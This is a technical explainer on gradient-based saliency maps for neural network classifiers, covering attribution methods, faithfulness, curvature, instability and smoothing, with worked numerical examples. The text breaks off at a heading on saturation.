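# Do gradient-based saliency maps faithfully explain highly nonlinear classifiers?

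## What is a gradient saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A gradient saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how fast a classifier's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. People use these maps to explain single predictions of neural networks, whose millions of learned parameters are hard to interpret directly. The same calculation works on any numerical input, such as the measured properties of a molecule, but the result is then a list of scores instead of a picture. Saliency maps are one kind of attribution, an assignment of importance scores to the input features for one prediction.

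The score is a derivative, which a computer can calculate exactly. But most people who look at a saliency map want to know what the classifier relied on when it labelled a photograph a dog, and a derivative only describes the classifier's response to infinitesimal changes in the photograph. Modern classifiers are highly nonlinear, so that response may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Researchers have argued about saliency maps for more than a decade because of this problem.

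### How the gradient comes about

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and Sₖ(x) stands for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

Pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The input gradient of the logit Sₖ is the list of its partial derivatives ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ, one for each pixel value. If a pixel's entry is 3, raising that pixel by 0.001 and leaving the rest unchanged raises the logit by about 0.003.

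Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but here it applies the chain rule all the way back to the pixels. Suppose a small network has two pixels, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The logit is three times the first unit plus five times the second. The forward pass gives hidden values of 1 and 0 and a logit of 3. The backward pass starts at the logit and multiplies by the weights, so a signal of 3 reaches the first hidden unit and a signal of 5 reaches the second. A ReLU passes the signal back only if its own input was positive, so the 5 stops at the second unit. The 3 continues to the pixels through the weights +1 and −1, which gives a gradient of (3, −3). The weight of 5 does not affect this gradient, although for an image with x₂ larger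 than x₁ the gradient would be (−5, 5).

A deep network repeats this over many layers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the resulting derivative as a sum over every path from the pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. One backward pass computes the derivatives for all pixels. Methods that cover or alter one part of the image at a time need a new forward pass for every part, which can take hours for a single image.

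### Where the maps come from

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions before deep networks became standard in image recognition. It used the gradient of the class probability, while later work mostly uses the gradient of the logit. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature makes the class more or less probable, and the size shows how strongly.

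In their largest experiment, Baehrens and colleagues described 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier (a smooth, probabilistic model) on 2,000 of them to predict which cause mutations, and computed gradients for the other 4,512. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to be mutagenic came near the top. The five known to have a detoxifying effect had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. Epoxide groups generally make a molecule mutagenic, but they don't have this effect in steroids, and almost all steroids with an epoxide group had a gradient just below zero for that feature. The result is impressive, but the setting was favourable because the model was smooth and each feature meant something to a chemist.

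Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to a deep image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their argument starts from a linear score, w·x + b, where they take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

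S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w is the input gradient at x₀

So they ranked the pixels of x₀ by the size of the entries in w. They used the logit because a probability can also rise when the scores of rival classes fall. A drawback, as *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out, is that a feature that adds the same amount to every logit has a nonzero gradient in each logit but no effect on the probabilities.

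Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects, by starting a colour-based segmentation from the most salient pixels. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, which had the advantage of training on more than image labels. The maps evidently carried some information about where objects were, but the segmentation step also helped, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

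Turning a gradient into a picture takes a few more decisions. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues displayed the largest absolute value. A pixel with derivatives of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 gets a score of 0.8, whereas adding the three would give −0.4. Dropping the sign also merges evidence for the class with evidence against it, which is why Ancona and colleagues left these maps out of their comparison. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) think that whether to keep the sign depends on the data. Handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so a positive gradient counts as evidence for the digit. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, and absolute values gave clearer pictures. They also found that a few pixels have gradients so much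 larger than the rest that the map can be almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

### Sensitivity and contribution in a linear model

People can disagree about which features matter even in a linear model, which has no curvature. For f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input, and changing the input by any amount δ, large or small, changes the output by exactly w·δ.

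In a linear model, the weight w is the sensitivity to a feature, and w times the input x is the feature's contribution. The two can rank features differently. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the second investment looks nearly ten times as important. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Sensitivity is the right measure for deciding where to put the next euro, and contribution for working out where the money came from. Simonyan and colleagues call sensitivity importance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly look at contributions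 when they debug linear models.

Both quantities depend on an arbitrary choice. Sensitivity depends on units. Measuring the first investment in thousands changes its weight to 1,050 but leaves its contribution at 105,000. Contribution depends on what counts as zero. If black is 0, a black pixel contributes nothing, so a map of contributions can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. If the image is recoded so that white is 0, the map can highlight the ball, although the classifier behaves the same as before. A contribution therefore always needs a reference point, even if it is unstated.

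### The other gradient methods

Most later methods are designed to come closer to measuring contribution rather than sensitivity, to produce a cleaner map, or both. Below, S is the logit of the class being explained.

Gradient times input multiplies the two feature by feature:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, a feature's gradient multiplied by its input value is exactly its contribution to the output. In a network, as Shrikumar and colleagues explain, this product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature went to zero.

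SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σₘ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at x + εₘ, with each εₘ drawn from Gaussian noise

Smilkov and colleagues saw good results with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred classifier, whose output is the original classifier's output averaged over nearby inputs. Strictly, SmoothGrad therefore explains the blurred function. Some descriptions of the method take absolute values before averaging, in which case the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed function.

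Integrated Gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the reference point explicit. It takes a baseline input x′, such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any baseline.

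Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass. Like ordinary backpropagation, it discards the signal at each ReLU where the forward activation was negative, but it also discards any negative backward signal. The values that reach the pixels are therefore no longer derivatives of the logit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, consider it a clear drawback that the method cannot identify features that count against the class.

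Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose small feature maps still correspond roughly to regions of the image. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the logit over that map, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap highlights coarse regions, while the other methods score each pixel individually.

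### Four readings of one picture

These methods often disagree. In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, Christoph Molnar applied three of them to a photograph of a dog with a book, which a standard network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Grad-CAM's map could still be faithful, because the network may not have used the part of the image where a person sees a greyhound. Molnar writes of a similar case, "We just do not know."

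Part of the trouble is that people look to the same picture for different things. There are at least four:

1. How the output responds to infinitesimal changes in each pixel.
2. How the output responds to larger changes, such as deleting a region.
3. Which features this particular prediction relied on.
4. Which features carry information about the class in the data.

The gradient gives the response to infinitesimal changes by definition. The whole dispute is about the other three.

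The features that carry information about a class can easily differ from the features a classifier uses. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In photographs where wolves usually stand in snow, both the snow and the shape of the animal carry information about the class. A map that highlighted the wolf's muzzle would therefore mark an informative feature but misrepresent how the classifier made its decision. A viewer who expects to see an animal would probably still prefer that map to one that highlighted the snow.

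Reliance is the hardest of the four to define. Deleting part of an image and checking whether the prediction changes doesn't always reveal it. If a picture contains two wolves and either is enough for the label, deleting either one alone changes nothing, yet it would be odd to say that the prediction relied on neither. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that an image has as many unknown importance scores as it has features, but only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many lists of scores are possible without further requirements.

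The founding papers already interpret the gradient in more than one way. Simonyan and colleagues describe salient pixels as those that need the least change to affect the score most, which is the gradient's literal meaning. In the next sentence they expect those pixels to coincide with the object's location, which is a hypothesis about trained networks and photographs. In their chemistry experiment, Baehrens and colleagues compared gradients with what chemists knew about toxic substructures, which tested whether the gradient finds class information in the data. But a chemist who wants to improve a drug has to add or remove a whole substructure, such as an epoxide group, and so needs to know how the classifier responds to larger changes. Baehrens and colleagues did test larger changes on small images of handwritten twos and eights, by moving each digit step by step in the direction of its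 gradient. Some twos gained the missing strokes of an eight, but others never became eights.

### Faithful to which changes?

An attribution is faithful, with respect to a stated set of changes to the input, if its scores correctly predict how the output responds to those changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) formalises this with a tolerance ξ, requiring the predicted and observed changes in the logit to differ by at most ξ for every change in the set. The usual definition of faithfulness, that an explanation reflects what the model really does, is too loose to test.

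A small example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much depends on the set. The function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, and its output at the input (1, 1) is 1. The gradient and gradient times input are both (1, 1) there. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (½, ½), because the output is zero if either feature is zero and the method splits the credit between them. These halves become predictions if each is read as the effect of moving its feature from zero to one, scaled down for smaller moves.

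| Change to the input (1, 1) | Actual change in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both features by 0.01 | +0.0201 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Set x₁ to zero | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| Set both features to zero | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The gradient is very nearly right about small changes and exactly right about deleting one feature, but it overstates the effect of deleting both by a factor of two. Integrated Gradients is right only about deleting both, which completeness guarantees. No pair of scores can be right about every deletion, because each score would have to be 1 and the two would also have to add up to 1. The the choice of baseline matters too. With a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients returns (0, 1) for the same function and input, because the path from that baseline changes only the second feature. So whether a map is faithful has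 no answer for this function until we specify the type of change and the baseline, and there is little reason to expect one for a network with a thousand classes.

A saliency map can be faithful in this sense even if the classifier is bad. For example, a map that highlights snow in the wolf photograph may be faithful and look wrong only because the classifier relies on snow to recognize wolves.

Madsen and colleagues add a second condition, validity, which requires changes of a kind the model was trained on. The condition suits their own company, Guide Labs, whose language model trains on masked text and so has a built-in way to leave a word out. But Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the underlying worry, which doesn't depend on any product. If scrambling the highlighted pixels lowers the score, the cause may be that the pixels were important, or only that the network wasn't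 trained on such strange images. One can still ask how a classifier responds to strange images, but a map may be faithful for those changes and not for the kind seen in training, or the reverse.

### Realistic changes and the data manifold

Researchers use geometry to separate realistic changes to an image from unrealistic ones. Each possible image is a point in a space. Nearly all of these points are television static, and the images that a camera or a pen might produce lie on or very close to a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along this surface changes a handwritten two into a slightly more slanted two, then into one with a thicker stroke. Moving off it adds a faint speckle that no pen would make. The tangent space at an image is flat and touches the manifold at that point, like a card held against a curved sheet of paper. It contains all the directions in which the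 image can change slightly and remain realistic. Directions that point out of the tangent space are off-manifold.

The room has three dimensions and the sheet has two. An image of 16 by 16 pixels is a point in a space of 256 dimensions, and nobody knows the exact dimension of its sheet. It is a widely shared assumption that realistic images form such a sheet.

Suppose the data have two features, and x₂ always equals x₁, a case Sarpong and Commey also consider. The data manifold is then the line x₂ = x₁, whose only tangent direction is (1, 1). Deleting x₁ from the input (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is off the line and so unlike anything in the data. A linear classifier with the logit 3x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (3, −1), which is the sum of a tangent part, (1, 1), and a part perpendicular to the line, (2, −2). Only the tangent part determines how the logit responds to realistic changes, such as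 raising both features by 0.01, which raises the logit by 0.02. The perpendicular part is twice as long and describes only changes that never occur in the data. A saliency map would show scores of 3 and 1, which combine the two parts.

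## How far from the input does the gradient describe the network?

The faster the gradient changes as the input moves away from the original image, the less accurately it predicts how larger changes, such as removing an ear or a patch of snow from a photograph, will affect the network's output. In deep networks, the gradient can change very quickly.

### The error of the linear approximation

Let δ be a change to the input x, and g the input gradient at x. The first-order Taylor approximation is

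S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + g·δ

If S is smooth, the error of this approximation is at most

½ · M · ‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. M is the maximum curvature between x and x + δ, the fastest rate at which the slope along a straight line can change. Formally, it is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. After a distance t, the slope in the direction of travel has changed by at most M·t, and integrating M·t over the length of the step gives the bound.

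The error for the product x₁·x₂ from the previous section can reach this bound. The product's curvature is at most 1 everywhere. Raising both features by 0.01 from (1, 1) is a step with a squared length of 0.0002, so the error can be at most 0.0001. The gradient predicts a change of +0.02 and the actual change is +0.0201, so the error equals the bound. Setting both features to zero instead is a step a hundred times as long, and its error of 1 is ten thousand times as large.

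Two images can look the same and still be far apart by the distance used in the bound. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Changing every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to see, but it is a step of length 3.9, compared with 1 for changing a single value from 0 to 1.

### Linear regions

In a network built from ReLUs, each ReLU is either on or off, depending on the sign of its input. As long as no ReLU switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels. The space of possible images therefore divides into regions, and inside each region the gradient is constant and describes the network exactly. The network curves only at the borders between regions, so the gradient's description becomes inaccurate only when a change to the image crosses a border.

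The small network from the previous section, with the logit 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has a single border, where x₁ equals x₂. At the input (2, 1), its gradient is (3, −3). Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.9 lowers the logit from 3 to 0.3, as the gradient predicts. For x₂ = 3, the gradient predicts a logit of −3, but the true value is 5 because the other hidden unit becomes active once x₂ passes 2. The slope jumps from −3 to 5 at that border, and x₂ then increases by 1 more, so the error is 8 × 1 = 8. On a path with many borders, each jump in slope adds an error proportional to the distance remaining after it.

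The curvature of a ReLU network is zero inside a region and infinite at a border, so the Taylor bound puts no finite limit on the error of the linear approximation for a step that crosses a border. In practice, the error depends on how many borders the step crosses and how much the gradient jumps at each. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and that the number of jumps in the gradient grows with it.

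How far from the input a single gradient describes the network seems to differ from image to image. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, changed eight photographs step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class, first using the original photograph's gradient throughout and then recomputing the gradient at every step. The original gradient was good enough for some photographs but misleading for others. In a photograph of a hummingbird on a feeder, the network gave the class "whistle" a probability of 0.06%. The original gradient for "whistle" highlighted both the bird and the feeder, while the recomputed gradients highlighted only the feeder. This is weak evidence, since there were only eight photographs, the judgement was by eye, and the recomputed gradients belong to altered images.

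### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues studied how similar the gradients at different inputs are in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest networks mapped one number to another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input gave practically no information about the gradient at the next, only 0.016 away.

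The reason lies in the paths through the network. In the sum over paths that makes up the gradient, a path counts only if every ReLU along it is on. Since the weights are random and average zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half of the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. After L layers,

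correlation between the two gradients = 1/2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

Skip connections slow this decay. They add a layer's input to its output, as in residual networks (ResNets), so that a signal can go around a ReLU instead of through it. Skip connections alone give a correlation of (3/4)ᴸ, which still shrinks exponentially. Combining them with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over a batch of inputs, and with a factor β that shrinks what each layer adds slows the decay much more. The correlation then falls only roughly as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer residual network, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 if β is 0.1, and 0.1 if β is 1. In an equally deep plain network, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Convolutional networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The gradients of different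 photographs still visibly shared structure in a 50-layer residual network, but in plain networks this structure quickly disappeared with depth.

These numbers do not apply directly to saliency maps. The theory covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, although they leave open how the two affect each other. The formula also assumes two inputs that turn on largely different units, which fits two unrelated photographs better than two nearly identical ones. If two inputs lie in the same region, their gradients are equal however deep the network is. The result makes it plausible that a deep network's gradient changes over short distances, but only measurements on trained networks can show how short those distances are.

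### A ripple in the output

Ordinary training need not remove such fast variation, because it only rewards correct outputs, and a function can have almost exactly the right outputs and a completely different gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding a fast, shallow sine wave to the training loss. The same calculation works for a logit.

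Suppose the logit is 2x, where x is the value of a single pixel, and add the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x). The output moves by at most 0.01, which would hardly ever change a prediction. But the derivative of the ripple is 10·cos(1000x), so the gradient, which was 2 everywhere, now oscillates between 12 (at x = 0) and −8 (at x = 0.00314). Depending on x, a saliency map could show the pixel as six times as important as before or as counting strongly against the class, although the two functions are nearly identical.

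The gradient of the rippled function is correct, but it describes the function accurately only over a tiny distance. The ripple's curvature reaches 10,000, so the Taylor bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only for steps of up to about 0.0014. That is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, which is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. If the pixel brightens by 1/255 from x = 0, a linear estimate from the gradient gives a rise of 0.047 in the logit, but the actual rise is 0.0008.

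In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that generalizes this kind of example. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behavior of the function on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out. For linear functions the gradient is informative, since the gradient and one output determine the whole function. But if the function may deviate from a linear one by any amount, however small, the gradient is uninformative, because for any finite sample of other inputs, one can change the function near x to give it any gradient at x without changing its outputs on the sample.

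Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with limits on both their steepness and how fast their gradient changes (the M in the Taylor bound), or if the gradient is known to be stable around the input in question. A limit on steepness alone is not enough. They count a gradient as informative if it rules out some behaviour in a very small neighbourhood. This is a low standard, yet gradients fail it for classes of functions as ordinary as polynomials of any degree. The theorem concerns, however, what a user could conclude from the gradient if the network might be any function in the class. Trained networks may be much smoother than the worst case, but anyone who relies on a gradient needs some reason to think so.

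### Instability in trained networks

The gradients of trained image classifiers seem to change sharply over very small distances from the input. Smilkov and colleagues moved in a straight line from a photograph to a copy with so little added noise that the two looked the same. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

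Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 photographs that a trained network had classified correctly. They compared maps before and after small changes to the photographs for three methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%, so the maps still had a good deal in common, and their overall shape changed little. Someone who only wants to know roughly where the map is bright may not notice a difference, but the scores of individual pixels are unreliable.

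Ghorbani and colleagues found that deliberately chosen changes to the input altered the saliency map much more than random changes of the same size. In one case the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but its maps still changed.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that the map of each resembled the map of an unrelated photograph. For example, they made a dog's map look like a cat's. They did this for 100 photographs with each of six methods, including the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The alterations were hardly visible, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They got comparable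 results on three other network architectures.

Both groups attribute the instability to curvature. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by approximately H·δ, where H is the Hessian. In a linear model H is zero, so the map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues add that tiny changes to an image's many pixels can add up to a large effect, which fits their finding that maps were more stable for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Their example, a single layer followed by a nonlinearity, can't explain the whole effect. Changing the input multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels can change only in a network with at least two layers.

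Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric account of how a map can change while the output does not. All the images for which the logit has a certain value form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface leaves the logit as it is, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. They prove that the direction of the gradient changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. Since ReLUs put sharp kinks in the surface, the proof replaces them with softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

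softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The function is very close to a ReLU when β is large and rounder when β is small. The bound on how much the map can change is proportional to β, but an upper bound only limits the instability and can't prove that curvature causes it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which computing the altered photographs' maps with a small β restored the original maps.

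Researchers disagree on whether this is a fault in the maps. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) hold that a small change to the input that doesn't affect the decision should not change the attributions much, and they consider this crucial for every explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods. They argue that the gradient is supposed to measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes and does so correctly for both images, but the network's sensitivity changes quickly between them.

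This defence is right if one reads the map as describing infinitesimal changes. Stability alone also means little, since a method that returned the same picture for every photograph would be perfectly stable. But the defence fails if the reader wants to know about larger changes. If two photographs look the same, removing the dog's ear is practically the same change in both and presumably has about the same effect on the logit. Two maps that give the ear very different scores can't both predict that effect correctly.

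### Smoothing

The obvious remedy is to average out the fast variation. One can also train networks to have lower curvature in the first place, but SmoothGrad works on a network that already exists. The blurred classifier whose gradient it estimates has the output

F(x) = average of S(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

To see why SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of F, raise pixel i by a small amount h and divide the change in F by h. Since F is an average, this quotient is the average of the corresponding quotients for S at each noisy input:

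[F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x)] / h = average of [S(x + ε + h·eᵢ) − S(x + ε)] / h

Here eᵢ stands for a change of 1 in pixel i alone. As h shrinks, each quotient on the right approaches the derivative of S at x + ε, unless x + ε lies exactly on a border between regions, which has probability zero. A ReLU network is continuous and has a maximum steepness, so none of the quotients can exceed that steepness, and their average approaches the average of the derivatives. Therefore

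∂F/∂xᵢ at x = average of ∂S/∂xᵢ at x + ε

and the right-hand side is SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies. The argument breaks down for functions that jump, because there the quotients grow without limit.

In the ripple example, the noise shifts the sine wave left and right, so its peaks and troughs cancel out on average. Averaging multiplies 0.01·sin(1000x) by exp(−(1000σ)²/2) and leaves the slope of 2 unchanged.

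| Noise level σ | Largest contribution of the ripple to the gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 6.1 |
| 0.002 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.00004 |

At a noise level of 0.005, the ripple has practically disappeared, and the gradient of the smoothed function is 2. These figures are for the exact average. With 50 noisy copies, the random error in the estimate would still be about 1, half the size of the slope, and reducing it to 0.00004 would take more than 30 billion copies. A map can therefore stop changing visibly while still some way from the exact average.

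Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network itself by replacing its ReLUs with softplus, a rounder function, when they compute the map. This needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input. They prove that the result equals SmoothGrad with nearly Gaussian noise for a one-layer network, but for deeper networks they only observe that the maps look similar. Both kinds of smoothing made the maps much harder to manipulate, even when the manipulation was designed to account for the smoothing.

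### What the smoothed map explains

A stable map of F describes F, but the classifier that labelled the photograph is S. This hardly matters in the ripple example, because the two functions never differ by more than about 0.01. But smoothing removes fast variation even when it is large. Suppose the ripple were 2·sin(1000x) instead. Brightening the pixel by a single step could then move the logit by more than 1, which may be enough to change the label. Noise of 0.005 would shrink this ripple to a height of 0.000007, and the smoothed gradient would again be 2. The map would look clean and stable but leave out the pixel's largest effect on the classifier. Researchers have known for years that barely visible changes to an image can alter the labels that real classifiers assign.

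Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise level by eye and found that the best level depends on the image. Even at 10%, the lower end of their range, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each value, so in a photograph with 150,000 values a typical noisy copy is at a distance of about 39 from the original. These copies are visibly grainy, and a camera is unlikely to produce them in good light. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some of their pixel values fall outside the valid range, and attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these values. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad works by averaging out meaningless fluctuations, but they also consider it possible that noise affects some textures more than others.

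Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a way to think about the choice of noise level. They treat an explanation as a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the network in some neighbourhood of the input. Suppose one looks for the list of weights w that comes closest to the network's gradients in that neighbourhood, by minimising

average of ‖∇S(x + ε) − w‖²

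where ∇S is the input gradient. The solution is the average gradient, because the mean of a set of vectors always has the smallest average squared distance to them. With Gaussian noise this is SmoothGrad, and as the noise shrinks to zero it becomes the plain gradient. If the neighbourhood instead consists of darker copies of the image, all the way down to black, a similar calculation gives Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Gradient times input is what remains if the copies are only very slightly darker.

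The gradients of 12 and 2 in the ripple example are both correct, but for different neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues prove that however accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as that of the best single linear model for all inputs. For a linear network that error is zero, so the theorem sets no limit, but the more nonlinear the network, the larger the error an explanation must have somewhere. Sarpong and Commey therefore count the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that a study should report with its maps.

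Han and colleagues also recommend choosing methods that recover the network's weights when the network is linear. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test, but Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fail because they return contributions instead of weights. Using this test therefore means assuming that sensitivity is the right thing to measure.

In their experiments, they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as measures of its economy and health, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, assuming that this would barely change the prediction if the method was good. When they altered the features by adding noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input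 did better. Both tests used the same network and predictions, so the result depended on how the researchers chose to alter the features.

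## When is the gradient zero although the feature matters?

A decision tree's gradient is zero at almost every input, so a gradient-based saliency map of the tree would be blank there. Suppose a lender's tree rejects everyone with an income below 30,000 euros and approves an applicant who earns 40,000. Earning one euro more or less wouldn't change this applicant's score, so the derivative with respect to income is zero. Yet the tree would reject the same applicant at an income of 29,000.

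### Models without a slope

A decision tree is piecewise constant, meaning its output is flat inside regions and jumps at their borders. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees, so they are piecewise constant too. So are neural networks whose hidden units can only be on or off, and networks that round their activations to a few levels to save memory. Rounding only the weights doesn't have this effect, because a ReLU network with rounded weights is still linear inside each region. The predicted label of any classifier is also piecewise constant, since it stays "dog" until the image crosses a border.

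In all these piecewise-constant models, the gradient is zero inside every region and does not exist at the borders. Inside a region, the blank saliency map correctly shows that an infinitesimal change to the input would not change the output. But it can't distinguish one such model from another, because they all have zero gradient at almost every input. Günther and colleagues use piecewise-constant functions as an example of when gradients are uninformative.

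### Why most networks have a gradient

Ordinary neural networks escape this problem because of how they learn. Suppose the first layer computes z = Wx + b, and let d be the list of derivatives of the training loss with respect to z. This is the error signal that reaches the first layer during backpropagation. By the chain rule,

gradient for the weights = d·xᵀ

gradient for the input = Wᵀd

A first-layer weight's gradient is the backpropagated signal at its hidden unit times the pixel value it multiplies. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the signals at all hidden units, weighted by the pixel's connections to them. If these signals were zero for every training image, the first-layer weights would never change. A network whose first layer has learned anything must therefore have had nonzero signals for many images, and sending those signals back through the first-layer weights usually gives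 a nonzero input gradient.

A saliency map starts the backward pass at a logit instead of the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss signal d is a weighted sum of the signals that start from the individual logits. The weight of logit k is the predicted probability Pₖ, or Pₖ − 1 for the correct class. So if d is nonzero, at least one logit's signal must be nonzero too. As the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, all the weights and the loss gradient approach zero, but the logit gradients need not.

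This argument doesn't guarantee a nonzero gradient at every image. Take a network with the logit

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1)

If x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1, both hidden units are on and each receives a backpropagated signal of 1. The two signals cancel at the pixels, so the input gradient is (0, 0). The logit is 2 throughout this region but rises outside it.

In a network of hard thresholds, the gradient is zero in every layer below a threshold, so gradient descent can't train those layers. Engineers train such networks with a surrogate gradient. The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which applies the hard threshold in the forward pass but treats its slope as 1 in the backward pass. Decision trees don't need gradients because their training algorithm searches for good thresholds directly. Gradients of exactly zero are therefore mainly a problem for models that people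 don't train by ordinary gradient descent, and for anyone who sees only a model's predicted labels.

### Saturation

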